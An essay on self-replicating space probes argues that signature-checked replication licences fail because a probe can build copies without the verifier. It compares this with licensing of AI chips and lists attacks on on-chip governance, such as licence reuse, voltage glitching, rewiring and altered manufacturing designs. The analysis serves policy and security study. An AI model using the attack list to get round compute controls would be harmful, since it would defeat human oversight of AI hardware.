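# Why unforgeable signatures cannot stop a self-replicating probe that builds copies without the signature check

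## Self-replicating probes, digital signatures and the replication licence

A self-replicating probe is a spacecraft that can build working copies of itself from material it finds at its destination. It would mine an asteroid or a moon, build several more probes and send them to other stars to do the same. Nobody has built one, but scientists have discussed the idea since the 1970s, partly as a cheap way to explore the galaxy and partly as a reason to doubt that other civilisations exist there.

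The civilization that launches the first probe (the origin) soon loses any practical means of supervising that probe's descendants, so it may want to build a limit on copying into the probes themselves. It could do this with digital signatures. The origin keeps a secret key, and every probe contains a part, the verifier, that blocks construction until it receives a permit signed with that key. Nobody else can forge the permit, so a probe with a working verifier should be unable to reproduce without the origin's consent.

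A self-replicating probe builds the signature verifier in each copy along with the other parts. If it leaves the verifier out, the copy needs no permit, however strong the signature is. How serious this objection is depends on how the probe stores its plans, what it can and cannot make, and whether other probes monitor it. A brief history comes first, followed by the facts about machine replication and digital signatures on which the objection rests.

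### Why anyone would want a limit

*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004), a survey of the field, credits Michael Arbib with the first proposal for self-replicating probes in the scientific literature, in 1974. Arbib imagined a sphere of such machines spreading outward from the home planet, and in the same passage he asked what would happen if they started to mutate.

The physicist Frank Tipler made the idea famous. Tipler (1980), in *Extraterrestrial intelligent beings do not exist*, argued that any civilization able to communicate by radio across interstellar distances could also build a self-replicating probe within a few centuries at most. He estimated that one probe would cost less than a billion dollars. Launching three would make total failure very unlikely, for about a tenth of what the Apollo programme cost. With chemical rockets and gravity assists, a probe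 could travel at about three ten-thousandths of the speed of light, and its descendants would cover the galaxy in 300 million years. The probes might also build better rockets on arrival and reach a twentieth of light speed. If stars were five light-years apart and construction took a century at each stop, each step would then take 200 years and the whole galaxy about four million. Both totals are much shorter than the age of the galaxy. Since no probes are here, Tipler concluded that no extraterrestrial civilization exists that could have sent them.

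The scheme is cheap because the original species pays only for the first few probes. Centauri Dreams, a weblog on interstellar flight, quotes Tipler's summary that the remaining stars get their probes "automatically, with no further expense to the original species". This automatic copying alarmed his critics. If each probe makes ten others, the eleventh generation has a hundred billion members, about one for every star in the galaxy by a low estimate, and the twelfth has ten for every star.

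In their 1983 reply to Tipler, as Centauri Dreams recounts it, Carl Sagan and William Newman argued that such probes resemble viruses too closely for anyone sensible to build them. Left to spread, the probes would consume a large share of the galaxy's raw material and endanger everyone, including their makers. On this view, the absence of probes is evidence that civilizations are prudent, and the galaxy may be full of them. But the argument assumes a much higher rate of replication than Tipler did, and its alarming result depends on that rate. It also requires every civilization to reach the same conclusion, since a single exception would be enough to fill the galaxy with probes. Probes could also become dangerous without anyone intending harm. Science Frontiers, a digest of scientific oddities, summarizes letters that *Physics Today* printed in 1982, including the objection that radiation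 in space could alter a probe's programs and therefore its objectives.

A dependable limit on copying would resolve much of this dispute, because an origin could then have the economy that Tipler described without the runaway replication that Sagan and Newman feared. *The prospect of von Neumann probes* (2022), an editorial introducing a set of papers on the subject, describes one proposal by the engineer Alex Ellery. He would give each machine a counter modelled on the telomeres that limit cell division in animals, and the machine's memory would degrade when the count ran out. The editorial also says that runaway replication requires several layers of protection, most of them still unexplored.

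The Foresight Institute's *Foresight Guidelines* are among the earliest written safeguards for artificial replicators. They concern molecular nanotechnology, the hoped-for ability to build objects atom by atom. A dozen people, including Merkle and the nanotechnology theorist K. Eric Drexler, drafted them during and after a workshop in Monterey, California, in February 1999. The institute's *Foresight Publishes Guidelines for Development of Nanotechnology* (2000) announced the first public version on 14 June 2000. The drafters had a precedent in the rules that American biologists had adopted for recombinant DNA some 25 years earlier. They wanted replicating systems to leave audit trails and to have built-in limits on proliferation. The means they listed included encrypted blueprints and dependence on broadcast signals or on substances not found in nature, but not a signed permit.

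Foresight Institute policy was that no artificial replicator should be able to replicate in a natural, uncontrolled environment. A self-replicating probe would be useless without that ability, so whoever launches one gives up the institute's plainest safeguard and has to rely on something subtler.

### How a machine builds a copy of itself

The mathematician John von Neumann worked out the logic of machine replication in the late 1940s. He had to get round an apparent regress. A machine that builds a copy of itself from a blueprint must also give the copy a blueprint, or the copy cannot replicate. But a blueprint of the whole machine would seem to need a description of the blueprint itself, which would need another, and so on. Sipper and Reggia (2001), writing in *Scientific American*, compare this to an architect drawing a perfect plan of the studio that contains the plan.

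Von Neumann's way out was to use the blueprint twice, in two different ways. In the version that Freitas and Merkle give, the replicator has these pieces:

- A, a constructor, which builds any machine X when it receives the description Φ(X);
- B, a copier, which duplicates a description without interpreting it;
- C, a controller, which switches A and B on in turn;
- Φ(A + B + C), a stored description of the other three.

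C first runs B, which makes a second copy of Φ(A + B + C). C then runs A, which reads the description as instructions and builds a new constructor, copier and controller. Finally, C attaches the spare description to the new machine and releases it. The result is a second (A + B + C) + Φ(A + B + C), identical to the first and equally able to reproduce.

The regress disappears because the description never has to describe itself. It covers only the body, and B copies the description. In the architect's case, Sipper and Reggia explain, the plan would include a photocopier, which the builders would use to copy the plan once the new studio was built. In living cells, the ribosomes, which assemble proteins, correspond roughly to A, the enzymes that duplicate DNA correspond to B, and the DNA is the description.

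Computer programs that print their own text use the same trick, and Freitas and Merkle give an English version. It consists of the instruction "Print the following statement twice, the second time in quotes", followed by the same words in quotation marks. Carrying out the instruction reproduces the whole text. The quoted words serve first as an instruction and then as text, as Φ does.

B's task is also much easier than copying a body directly, because a description is a string of symbols that B can copy in order. A body has parts connected in every direction, so a machine that tried to copy one would have trouble keeping track of what it had already recorded.

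Von Neumann then added a device, D, which can be anything. If A + B + C receives the description Φ(A + B + C + D), it builds a machine that contains D and attaches the new description, so every descendant of that machine also has a D. In a probe, D might be a telescope, a radio or a rocket engine. The verifier is also a D. It takes no part in building or copying, and it reaches the next generation because the description lists it and A builds what the description lists.

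Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), who retell the scheme in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, explain that random damage to the parts of the description covering A, B or C leaves sterile offspring. Damage confined to D produces offspring that replicate as well as before and pass on the altered D. Some devices still matter a great deal to a probe that has to cross interstellar space, since an error in the engine may strand it, but the probe doesn't need a licence check to travel or replicate.

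Von Neumann made A a universal constructor, meaning a machine that can build any finite machine composed of a given list of parts, provided it has a description of that machine and enough parts. "Universal" is slightly too strong a word. Freitas and Merkle cite Barry McMullin's objection that universality depends heavily on which parts are on the list, and that a designer cannot assume that the constructor can build itself. In 1984 Christopher Langton found a pattern of 86 cells in a computer model that copies itself and can do nothing else, which showed, as Freitas and Merkle put it, that universal construction is sufficient for self-replication but not necessary.

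An origin could therefore hope for a probe that can build exactly its own kind and little more, but there are reasons to want a more capable one. Tipler wanted his probes to build radio beacons, space colonies and better rockets than the ones they had arrived on, all from programs that might reach them long after launch. A constructor that can build all of these can certainly build a probe without the signature check.

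### What a signature does

A digital signature is a number attached to a message that lets anyone check who approved the message and whether it has changed since. The origin first generates keys by running a randomized procedure that produces two matched numbers, the secret key and the public key. The origin guards the secret key at home and puts the public key in every probe. Signing computes a signature from the secret key and a message. Verification takes the public key, the message and the signature and returns yes or no.

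A replication licence is a signed message that permits a stated act of copying. A minimal one might look like this:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Serial number | 4471 |
| Holder | Probe 12 |
| Permitted copies | 2 |
| Signature | 7 |

The signature comes from a toy version of RSA, a widely used scheme from the late 1970s, with numbers small enough to work by hand. The origin picks two prime numbers, 5 and 11, and multiplies them to get 55. The public key is the pair (55, 3). To find the secret key, the origin uses the two primes to calculate (5 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 40. The secret key is 27, because 3 × 27 = 81, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 40. To sign, the origin first condenses the text of the licence into a short number, its digest, by a fixed public method. Say the digest is 13. The origin raises 13 to the power 27, divides by 55 and keeps the remainder, 7, as the signature.

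The verifier in probe 12 does not contain the number 27. It cubes the signature, 7 × 7 × 7 = 343, divides by 55 and gets a remainder of 13. It then computes the digest of the licence, which is also 13, and outputs yes. If someone changes the permitted copies from 2 to 200, the digest changes too, perhaps to 41, and the signature no longer matches it.

A forger can easily break the toy version by factoring 55 into 5 times 11 and using the factors to recover the secret key. Real RSA keys use products with over six hundred digits, which nobody knows how to factor on existing computers. A large quantum computer could factor them, so an origin that plans for millions of years would choose a different scheme, but the three procedures would be the same.

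A probe can check any number of licences with the public key, and it does no harm if an enemy reads this key, because the signatures are unforgeable. This means that without the secret key, nobody can feasibly sign a new licence with a signature that an honest verifier accepts.

A probe could still reuse an old signature, because a licence is a string of symbols that can be copied. It could present the same licence a hundred times or pass it to the copies it builds. To prevent this, each licence also includes a serial number and names its holder. The verifier rejects a licence if the serial number has already been used or the holder is a different probe. These checks depend on the verifier's stored data about which serial numbers have been used and which probe it is in, and the signature doesn't protect that data.

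Verifying a signature produces a yes or a no. A no can stop replication only if some hardware or software blocks the constructor in response.

### From arrival to launch

No one seems to have published a design for a signed replication licence. However, engineers have described the factory, so we can work out where a licence would have to go.

The factory comes from a study that Freitas carried out in 1979 and 1980, the first quantitative engineering analysis of a complete self-replicating probe. In the summary by Freitas and Merkle, the probe delivers a "seed" of 443 tons to its destination. The seed includes mining robots, chemical processors, fabricators, assemblers and a central computer that holds the self-description in six redundant stores. It first builds more of itself, doubling every 53.7 years, until it has grown into a large factory. The factory then builds new probes, each of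 107,000 tons without fuel and each with a seed of its own aboard, and launches them to the next stars. (Freitas's list also has robots called verifiers, but those inspect workmanship and have nothing to do with permits.)

The reconstructed part begins when the factory is ready to build its first child:

1. The probe obtains a licence, by radio from the origin or from a stock that it has carried since launch.
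2. The verifier checks the signature against the public key, compares the holder's number with its own, and looks up the serial number in its record of spent licences.
3. If everything matches, the verifier marks the serial number as spent and releases the constructor for the permitted number of copies. If anything fails, the constructor stays locked.
4. The controller runs the copier and the constructor. Because the blueprint includes the verifier, the child has one too, with the same public key inside.
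5. The parent gives the child a new holder's number, fuels it and launches it. The child starts with no permission to copy and needs a licence of its own at the next star.

Sending licences by radio lets the origin decide whether each copy is built, but it is very slow. A probe a thousand light-years away that asks for permission waits two thousand years for the answer, whereas Tipler allowed only a century for construction. A stock of licences signed in advance removes the wait. A hundred billion licences of a hundred bytes each take up ten terabytes, which a ship of 107,000 tons could easily carry. However, the origin then has to settle the probes' whole family tree before launch and cannot change it later.

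The origin also has to decide what counts as a copy. Freitas's seed duplicates much of its own machinery before it builds any probes, so a licence that covers only finished spacecraft leaves decades of growth unchecked. A stricter scheme could require a licence for every new fabricator, but that would take many more licences and a check inside every workshop.

Under either rule, the child in step 4 has a verifier only because its parent followed a blueprint that included one. The signature on the licence covers the serial number, the holder and the number of copies, but not what the constructor then builds.

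## The argument, premise by premise

A probe with a genuine licence for one copy could pass every check and then build a child that has no verifier. Nobody would have forged a signature or tampered with the parent's verifier. This is consistent with everything cryptographers have proved about signatures because of what they mean by "unforgeable".

### The definition of unforgeability

In *A Digital Signature Scheme Secure Against Adaptive Chosen-Message Attacks*, Goldwasser, Micali and Rivest (1988) gave the definition of signature security that cryptographers still use. They complained that people had been calling signature schemes secure without specifying the attack, so it was no surprise when somebody broke the schemes in an unforeseen way. They instead specified separately what the attacker has to work with and what counts as a success.

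The weakest attacker has only the public key. A stronger one has also seen some signed messages. The strongest can choose which messages the signer signs, and can study each signature before choosing the next message. Goldwasser and colleagues call this an adaptive chosen-message attack, and they compare the signer to a notary who has to sign more or less any document on demand. An origin that answers requests for licences is in a similar position. Its probes decide when to ask and supply some of the details, and an eavesdropper could collect signed licences for millions of years.

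Attacks also differ in how much they achieve. In a total break, the attacker computes the secret key. In a universal forgery, the attacker finds another efficient way to sign any message. A selective forgery is a valid signature on one message that the attacker chose in advance, and an existential forgery is a valid signature on any new message, even gibberish. Gibberish would be useless as a replication licence, but a scheme that prevents existential forgery also prevents the other three.

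The toy version of RSA, with the public key (55, 3), shows why it matters whether attackers can choose the messages. A licence with the digest 13 has the signature 7. Suppose an attacker also persuades the origin to sign a licence with the digest 2. Its signature is 18, because 18 cubed is 5,832, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 55. The attacker multiplies the two signatures to get 126, which leaves a remainder of 16 when divided by 55. Cubing 16 gives 4,096, which leaves 26, the product of the two digests. So 16 is a valid signature for the digest 26, and the attacker produced it without the secret key. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that plain RSA has this weakness at any key size. In practice, designers put the digest into a long fixed format that a product of two signatures will almost never match.

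The full definition takes the form of a contest:

1. The signer generates a pair of keys and gives the attacker the public one.
2. The attacker asks for signatures on many messages, choosing each after seeing the earlier answers.
3. The attacker produces a message that the signer never signed, together with a proposed signature.
4. The verification procedure runs on this message and signature, using the public key. If the output is yes, the attacker wins.

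A scheme is unforgeable if no attacker with a feasible amount of computing has more than a negligible chance of winning. "Feasible" and "negligible" are defined in terms of a security parameter, k, which sets things like key length. "Feasible" means the attacker's running time grows no faster than some polynomial in k. "Negligible" means the chance of winning eventually falls below one divided by any polynomial in k as k grows.

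Goldwasser and colleagues proved that their own scheme meets this standard as long as factoring large numbers is hard. Cramer (1994), in *Secure Signature Schemes Based on Interactive Protocols*, described the standard as the strongest in their classification and showed how to build practical schemes that meet it from other hard problems. An origin can therefore choose among several schemes. The argument against signed replication licences does not depend on any flaw in the chosen scheme or on anyone stealing the key.

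The weak point is step 4. In that step, the verification procedure always runs, and runs correctly, because it is part of the rule that decides who wins, so the attacker cannot skip it. The theorem therefore limits only the chance that someone without the secret key finds a new message and a signature that the procedure accepts. A constructor that starts work without running the procedure doesn't need such a pair, so the theorem, though still true, doesn't apply to it.

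The definition also doesn't count reusing a signature as forgery. Goldwasser and colleagues compare reuse to passing round an authentic autograph. A licence includes a serial number and the holder's name to deal with reuse.

A signature can therefore authenticate a licence but cannot enforce it. Enforcement requires something that stops construction when a machine has no licence. Similarly, even if nobody could forge a train ticket, people could still travel without one from stations that have no barriers or inspectors.

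### The five premises

Several writers on replicators have made parts of the argument against signed licences, but nobody seems to have published the whole of it. Reconstructed as a list of premises, it runs:

1. A licence limits copying only through a machine that verifies it and withholds construction if verification fails.
2. For a self-replicating probe, that machine is the probe itself.
3. The probe's constructor can build the probe without its verifier, since the verifier does no building.
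4. At least one probe can obtain a blueprint for this unchecked copy.
5. At least one probe will build it.

If the first four premises are true, an unlicensed line of probes can arise without anyone forging a signature, and if the fifth is also true, one does. The line continues because the unchecked copy inherits the shortened blueprint.

Premise 1 is nearly true by definition, since a signature authenticates a licence but does not enforce it. None of the replies disputes this. But the premise allows the verifying machine to be outside the constructor, where it could be a separate shipyard or a neighbour that destroys unlicensed probes.

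Premise 2 rules out those alternatives because the probe is so far from its origin. On Earth, an authority can keep control of a factory it does not own. Phoenix and Treder (2003), in *Safe Utilization of Advanced Nanotechnology*, proposed such a system for nanofactories, hypothetical machines that would assemble products from molecules. They wanted nanofactories to be relatively large, self-contained and centrally controlled, and argued that a controlled one would pose no inherent danger. The owner of a controlled factory still has to live near the people who control it. An origin a thousand light-years away cannot rely on being nearby, so it has to build the control into the probe itself.

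Adding more signatures doesn't change where the check takes place. The origin could include a digest of the approved blueprint in each licence, so that the licence permits only that exact design. But the component that compares the digest with what the constructor is actually building would also be part of the probe. Having other probes check the licence does challenge premise 2, because a probe that leaves out its own verifier can't leave out its neighbour's.

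Premise 3 needs the most defence, because it does not follow from a probe's ability to copy itself. The Foresight Institute's *Self-replicating machines and risk* shows why by comparing two imaginary nanofactories. One turns acetylene into tiny building blocks and assembles the blocks into products. The other is supplied with ready-made blocks and only assembles them, which is perhaps a tenth of what the first machine does. Both can make the same range of products. The simpler machine is fairly easy to build entirely out of blocks, so it can copy itself. The more capable one can't, because making its block-making machinery too would take perhaps a hundred times as much equipment. The more capable machine can therefore build the simpler one, but neither can build the more capable one.

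Whether premise 3 holds depends on how the constructor works. If it follows whatever description it receives, the premise holds, because the verifier is one entry in the description and the constructor can build from a description that omits it. The premise is less certain for a constructor with fixed tools. Langton's self-copying pattern can build only itself, and a probe might be similarly limited if, say, the clamp that holds the engine during assembly grips the verifier's casing. But the clamp could grip an empty casing, and a constructor as limited as Langton's could not build the other things Tipler wanted his probes to build.

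The origin might instead have the verifier do part of the construction, so that a probe without a verifier could not work. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes something like this for computer chips. Thousands of small circuits in each chip would carry out simple but essential operations, such as adding numbers or routing data, and would stop when their authorization ran out. If a probe's constructor depended on such circuits, removing them would disable the constructor.

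But a probe can build different circuits. An adder that always adds is simpler than one that adds only with permission, and a constructor that can make the complicated version should be able to make the simple one. Combining the check with essential work protects a finished machine against alteration, but it does much less against a manufacturer, who can build circuits that do the same work without the check. A more promising way to make premise 3 false is to withhold a part or substance that every working probe needs, so that no constructor in the field can complete a copy by itself.

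Premise 4 concerns information. Even a universal constructor needs a description of what it is building. If the self-description in a probe's memory is readable, someone or something can turn it into a blueprint for an unchecked copy by finding the entry for the verifier, removing it and reconnecting whatever the verifier switched on.

A replicator, as people usually understand the term, already contains the starting material for that edit. Jacobstein (2006), in *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development*, a later version of the Foresight safeguards, defines an autonomous replicator as a device that contains enough processing and fabrication machinery to build devices like itself, along with the design instructions to direct the work and the means of interpreting them. A self-replicating probe has both the machinery and the instructions, and neither depends on a permit.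 Premises 3 and 4 add only that the probe can build a copy of itself with one part missing, and that it can get instructions for doing so.

An origin could try to make premise 4 false by encrypting the blueprint, keeping the decrypted version in a sealed module, or removing the blueprint altogether. In a broadcast architecture, constructors store no plans and follow instructions sent from outside. Freitas and Merkle call this a primary route to a safe design for molecular replicators, but over interstellar distances the instructions would be slow to arrive, as licences sent by radio are. All of these measures could also fail if a probe can learn the plans by taking another probe apart.

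Under premises 3 and 4, a probe can build an unchecked copy. Premise 5 is the further claim that one will. A constructor that works properly builds what its blueprint lists and has no tendency to leave things out. So someone could accept the first four premises and still expect no unchecked copies, on the grounds that nothing would ever cause a probe to make one.

The possible causes include a copying error, a fault in the controller, a deliberate decision by a probe and interference by a stranger, and they differ greatly in likelihood. Jacobstein concedes that a "sophisticated and determined adversary" can get round most embedded controls, but this supports premise 5 only if there is an adversary. If the probes have no motive to evade the licence and never meet anyone who does, the only remaining causes are accidents, which engineering can make rare. Premise 5 therefore has weaker support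 than the other four, which follow mostly from what a self-replicating probe is.

Premise 5 is easier to accept because it requires only that one probe build one unchecked copy, at any time in the history of a fleet that might number a hundred billion. An origin that denies it is predicting that no probe in that fleet will ever do so. One way to defend the prediction is to design the constructor to refuse any blueprint without a verifier, but that refusal then has to survive in every generation.

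### Phones, games consoles and AI chips

Signature checks restrain some machines even when their owners want to remove the checks. Many phones and games consoles run only software that the manufacturer has signed, even though the owner can take the device apart. If the argument about probes implied that these locks never work, it would be mistaken.

The usual technique is secure boot. When the device starts, a small permanent program in the hardware checks the manufacturer's signature on the firmware, the low-level software that operates the device. If the signature is valid, the firmware runs and checks the next layer of software, and so on. If it isn't, the device doesn't start. Owners sometimes defeat these locks by finding a programming mistake or altering the circuits, but not by manufacturing a new phone that lacks the permanent program.

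Proposals to license AI chips, the specialized processors that companies use to train and run large AI systems, are an even closer match. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2024), a Washington think tank, introduced the term "on-chip governance mechanisms" for secure physical mechanisms built into chips that could limit what unauthorized holders do with them. In one version, called offline licensing, a chip works only while it has a valid licence from a regulator.

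Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, gives a detailed design in which the licence is a small signed file with three entries: the chip it is for, the licence's identification number, and the number of clock cycles it permits. These correspond almost exactly to the holder, serial number and permitted copies in a replication licence. Petrie's example allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which would last about eight days on a chip running at 1.5 billion cycles a second.

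When the chip starts, it looks for a stored licence and checks that the licence carries the chip's number, that the licence number is higher than any it has used before, that the allowance is plausible, and that the signature is valid under the regulator's public key. If any check fails, the chip does not compute. If all of them pass, it records the licence as used and adds the licensed cycles to a meter, which counts down as the chip works. When the meter reaches zero, the chip stops and looks for another licence. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) also allows for a milder penalty, in which a chip with an expired licence keeps running at reduced capacity.

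Petrie's scheme would not work without secure boot. The firmware contains both the regulator's public key and the instructions to stop, so an attacker who could load different firmware would remove both and would not need to forge a licence. Old firmware is also a danger, because it has a valid manufacturer's signature but no licensing code. Petrie therefore also requires a hardware counter that can only go up, which stops the chip from accepting any firmware version below the current minimum.

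One signature check thus protects another, and the chain ends in circuits that nothing else on the chip verifies. That is reasonable for an AI chip, since the customer did not make those circuits and can't replace them, but in a self-replicating probe, the parent probe would have made those circuits.

The 2025 design for embedded off-switches moves the licence check into circuits. Each small security block generates a random number and sends it out for approval. It then verifies the signed reply and adds to its own allowance, which starts at zero whenever the chip powers up. A block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so ten thousand of them would occupy about half a per cent of an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip with 80 billion transistors. Petrie observes that an attacker usually has to succeed only once, but against this design has to defeat thousands of separate blocks without damaging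 the chip.

Petrie also lists eight kinds of attack on the chip itself. An attacker could produce a false licence only by exploiting a weakness in the cryptography or stealing a secret from a block that stores one. The other six attacks leave the signature scheme intact. An attacker could reuse a genuine licence, exploit a mistake in the logic, send work through circuits that no block controls, disturb the voltage so that a check misfires, rewire the chip with a focused ion beam, or corrupt the design or the manufacturing. The thousands of blocks give no protection against this last attack, because a manufacturer working from an altered design can omit them all. To counter it, he proposes that auditors check the final design, then take apart a sample of the finished chips and photograph the circuits.

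Customers rarely have a chance to tamper with the manufacturing of their chips, but a self-replicating probe has one every time it makes a copy, and no auditor is there to examine the copy.

Applied to a customer with a licensed AI chip, the five premises come out like this:

| Premise | Self-replicating probe | Customer with an AI chip |
|---|---|---|
| The licence works only through a machine that checks it | True | True |
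| The machine that checks is in the holder's hands | True, since it is the holder | True |
| The holder can manufacture a version without the check | True, if the constructor follows any blueprint | False for almost every customer |
| The holder can obtain the design | True, if the stored blueprint is readable | Usually false |
| Some holder will build it | Depends on faults and motives | Likely, if any could |

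The important difference is in the third row. Smugglers and thieves have plenty of motive and already have the AI chip. They lack its design, but even if they stole the complete plans, they would still need one of the most complicated factories in the world to build it.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews twenty proposed mechanisms and concludes that hardware-level governance depends on the concentration of advanced chip manufacturing. In 2023, fewer than two dozen facilities could make chips in the more advanced size classes, and only three companies, TSMC, Samsung and Intel, worked at the leading edge. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) makes licensing conditional on manufacturers building the feature into future hardware, which would probably require regulation or a treaty. A few companies could meet that condition, and their customers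 would be unable to remove the feature.

A state with its own advanced chip factories, however, could make chips without the licence check. The strength of the regulator's signature would then be irrelevant, just as the strength of the origin's signature is irrelevant to a probe built without the check. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, report that the American decision to sell Nvidia's H200 chips to China does not appear to have altered China's drive to produce its own AI technology. How close China is to that goal remains in dispute. Ansari cites one assessment that China is generations behind in key kinds of chipmaking equipment and another that some of its chips are approaching parity with recent Western designs.

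*The Closing Window* (2026) recommends that governments preserve the concentration by restricting exports of chipmaking equipment and, at a minimum, allowing them only to places likely to comply with a future verification regime. The restrictions are meant to keep the third premise false by controlling who can manufacture, much as an origin might withhold a vital part from its probes.

There may be little time to introduce licensing enforced by hardware, which Ansari says still needs research. He cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms on chips, plus another four years for them to spread widely, and he expects manufacturing to stay concentrated for about as long. The best example of signatures restraining a machine therefore depends on concentrated manufacturing, which could end within a decade.

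Even while the concentration lasts, chip licensing is easier than replication licensing because it can tolerate some failures. Petrie aims to prevent the unauthorized use of 10,000 chips or more, so a few dozen unlocked ones would do little harm. Ansari likewise argues that tamper resistance doesn't have to be perfect. Against companies and criminal groups, it has to make evasion more expensive than compliance, and against states it has to ensure that tampering leaves evidence. Both standards depend on the attacker having to repeat the work for each chip. But a probe that omits the verifier has one less part to build, and its descendants inherit the shorter blueprint, so no one has to edit it again.

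## How an unchecked copy could arise, and how few are needed

An unchecked copy could arise if a probe miscopies its blueprint, if its controller decides to leave out the verifier, or if an outsider captures a probe and redesigns it. Error correction can make copying errors extremely rare with modest overhead, but it does not prevent deliberate changes.

### Errors in copying the blueprint

Any physical copier occasionally gets a symbol wrong. In *To Evolve or Not to Evolve?*, Ellery and Eiben consider how often this would happen in the self-replicating machines they hope to build on the Moon. Spacecraft communications typically get one bit in a million wrong, and human cells make about one error per hundred million letters of DNA. Space engineers routinely achieve one in a billion, and Ellery and Eiben would like an error rate of one in 10¹⁵.

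The simplest way to lower the error rate is to store several copies of the blueprint and take a vote on each bit. Suppose each stored bit has a one-in-a-million chance (10⁻⁶) of being wrong. With three copies, the vote fails only if two are wrong, and since there are three possible pairs, the chance is about 3 × 10⁻¹². With five copies, three must be wrong, which can happen in ten ways, so the chance is about 10⁻¹⁷. Five copies take five times the memory of one, but make errors a hundred billion times rarer. Ellery and Eiben suggest five copies, by analogy with the five computers on the Space Shuttle.

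Error-correcting codes use memory more efficiently. In the simplest Hamming code, every four bits of data come with three check bits, each of which records whether a different group of three data bits contains an odd or an even number of ones. If one bit flips, the pattern of failed checks shows which one. A Reed–Solomon code commonly used on spacecraft adds 32 check symbols to every 223 symbols of data, which takes about 14% more memory and allows the repair of any 16 damaged symbols in the block. Engineers can also put one code inside another. The error rate falls exponentially as the resources devoted to correction increase linearly.

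A probe could also refuse to use a damaged blueprint. Wiley (2011), in *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth*, revives Tipler's answer to the fear of mutation, which was to build in restrictions so deep that an altered probe would never work. Wiley thinks a simple checksum of the blueprint, much like the digest of a licence, might be enough. Encrypting the blueprint would have a similar effect, because small errors in an encrypted file tend to garble whole blocks of it.

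Most errors that damage the verifier would not produce an unchecked copy. If the constructor needs a signal from the verifier to start, a probe without a verifier cannot reproduce. A dangerous error has to remove or disable the verifier and also leave the constructor permanently switched on.

However, some controls could fail in a way that allows more copying. Ellery (2022), in *Curbing the fruitfulness of self-replicating machines*, describes his telomere-like counter as a strip of blank memory cells. Each machine physically removes one cell before it copies itself, and its offspring inherit the shortened strip. A second counter limits the machine to two offspring per generation. Ellery warns that if the second counter malfunctions, the machine could replicate without limit, much as a cancer cell does. As a last defence, he would store a computer virus that cripples the machine's neural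 networks if it starts on a third offspring. An error could disable the virus too, but unlimited replication would then require two rare failures in the same lineage.

### Errors in the machinery

Error-correcting codes protect the blueprint but not the tools that carry it out. Kowald (2015), in *Why Is There No Von Neumann Probe On Ceres?*, argued that probes would eventually fail because of inaccurate tools, even if no bit in their computers ever changed. Machines cut, weld and weigh with limited accuracy. If they build the next generation of machines slightly wrong, those machines will do worse work.

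Kowald took the idea from biology. Ribosomes assemble a cell's proteins and are themselves partly protein, so they build parts of other ribosomes. Mathematical models from the 1970s showed that below a critical level of accuracy, each generation of ribosomes is worse than the last until protein production collapses, which biologists call an error catastrophe. Above that level, where living cells normally operate, the error rate becomes stable.

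For probes, Kowald offered what he called a toy model. The quality of a probe after n generations is S(n) = qⁿ, where q is the fraction of function that survives each copying. The time needed to build a copy is

T(n) = k / (S(n) − S_d)

where S_d is the quality at which construction fails and k sets the overall speed. He assumed a 5% loss per generation, failure at 10% of the original quality, and 500 years to build the first copy. The probes slow down from the start and break down after 45 generations. With stars five light-years apart and probes travelling at a hundredth of light speed, they cover the first 100 light-years in 29,000 years and the next 100 in another 114,000. They never get beyond 225.

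The toy model assumes decline. Kowald concedes that designers could keep a probe above the threshold, but he doubts that any would want to. Even a species that lived for a few thousand years would gain little from a probe that took tens of thousands of years to reach its target, so its engineers would accept less accuracy for faster copying.

If Kowald is right, the origin hardly needs licences, because an unchecked copy would inherit the same deteriorating tools and its descendants would fail too. At the spacing he assumes between stars, a sphere 225 light-years in radius contains fewer than 400,000 of the galaxy's hundred billion or more stars.

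Ellery (2025), in *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*, replies that error correction in the blueprint eliminates the catastrophe, and that precision measurement and calibration can preserve manufacturing quality. Error correction in the blueprint doesn't address Kowald's argument, which never depended on software errors. Calibration is a better answer, because a probe doesn't have to use its parent's tools as its standard of length. It can use the wavelength of light from a particular kind of atom, which is the same at every star. Workshops can also produce things more accurate than what they start with. Machinists used to make flat plates by grinding three of them against one another in pairs, until all three were flatter than before.

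But instruments wear out too. Centauri Dreams' *A Metallurgist's Doubts About Self-Replicating Probes* (2026) points out that engineers have almost no data on machines more than about 50 years old, while an interstellar voyage might last tens of thousands of years. Radiation damages materials, solder joints slowly diffuse, and the repair systems also age. Calibration helps only if enough of the instruments still work on arrival.

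Nobody can settle the dispute without building such machines. But Kowald's economic argument fits poorly with an origin that issues replication licences, because a civilization that plans to control its probes for millions of years evidently cares about what happens long after its present members die. It would be unwise to count on it to build probes that wear out.

Faulty machinery is a lesser threat to the licence than a faulty blueprint, because a probe builds its children from the blueprint. Suppose a manufacturing defect disables one probe's verifier and leaves its constructor switched on. That probe can copy itself without permission, but its blueprint still includes a sound verifier. If its tools are good enough to build one, all its children will need licences. A whole line of unchecked probes requires a change to the blueprint.

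### The chance of at least one accident

To estimate how rare such a change has to be, we need the number of copying events. Ellery considers a fleet in which every probe builds two offspring per generation for 24 generations. The parents keep building too, so the population triples each generation, and a single probe grows to 3²⁴, or about 2.8 × 10¹¹, probes.

Ellery's paper gives 424 billion for this case, although the formula printed there yields 282 billion. The larger figure comes from adding the populations at the end of every generation, 3 + 9 + 27 and so on up to 3²⁴, which counts each surviving probe again in each generation. The formula in his earlier paper with Eiben does this. The breeding rule makes a much bigger difference. Freitas and Merkle also describe replicators that have a single brood and then stop. With two offspring each, these would number fewer than 34 million after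 24 generations.

Every probe except the first is the result of one copying event, so there are about 2.8 × 10¹¹ of those as well. Let p be the probability that one event produces a viable unchecked copy with an altered blueprint. If the events are independent, the chance that none of N events does so is (1 − p)ᴺ, and the chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ ≈ 1 − e^(−pN)

| Probability per copying event | Expected number of unchecked copies | Chance of at least one |
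|---|---|---|
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 28 | Near certainty |
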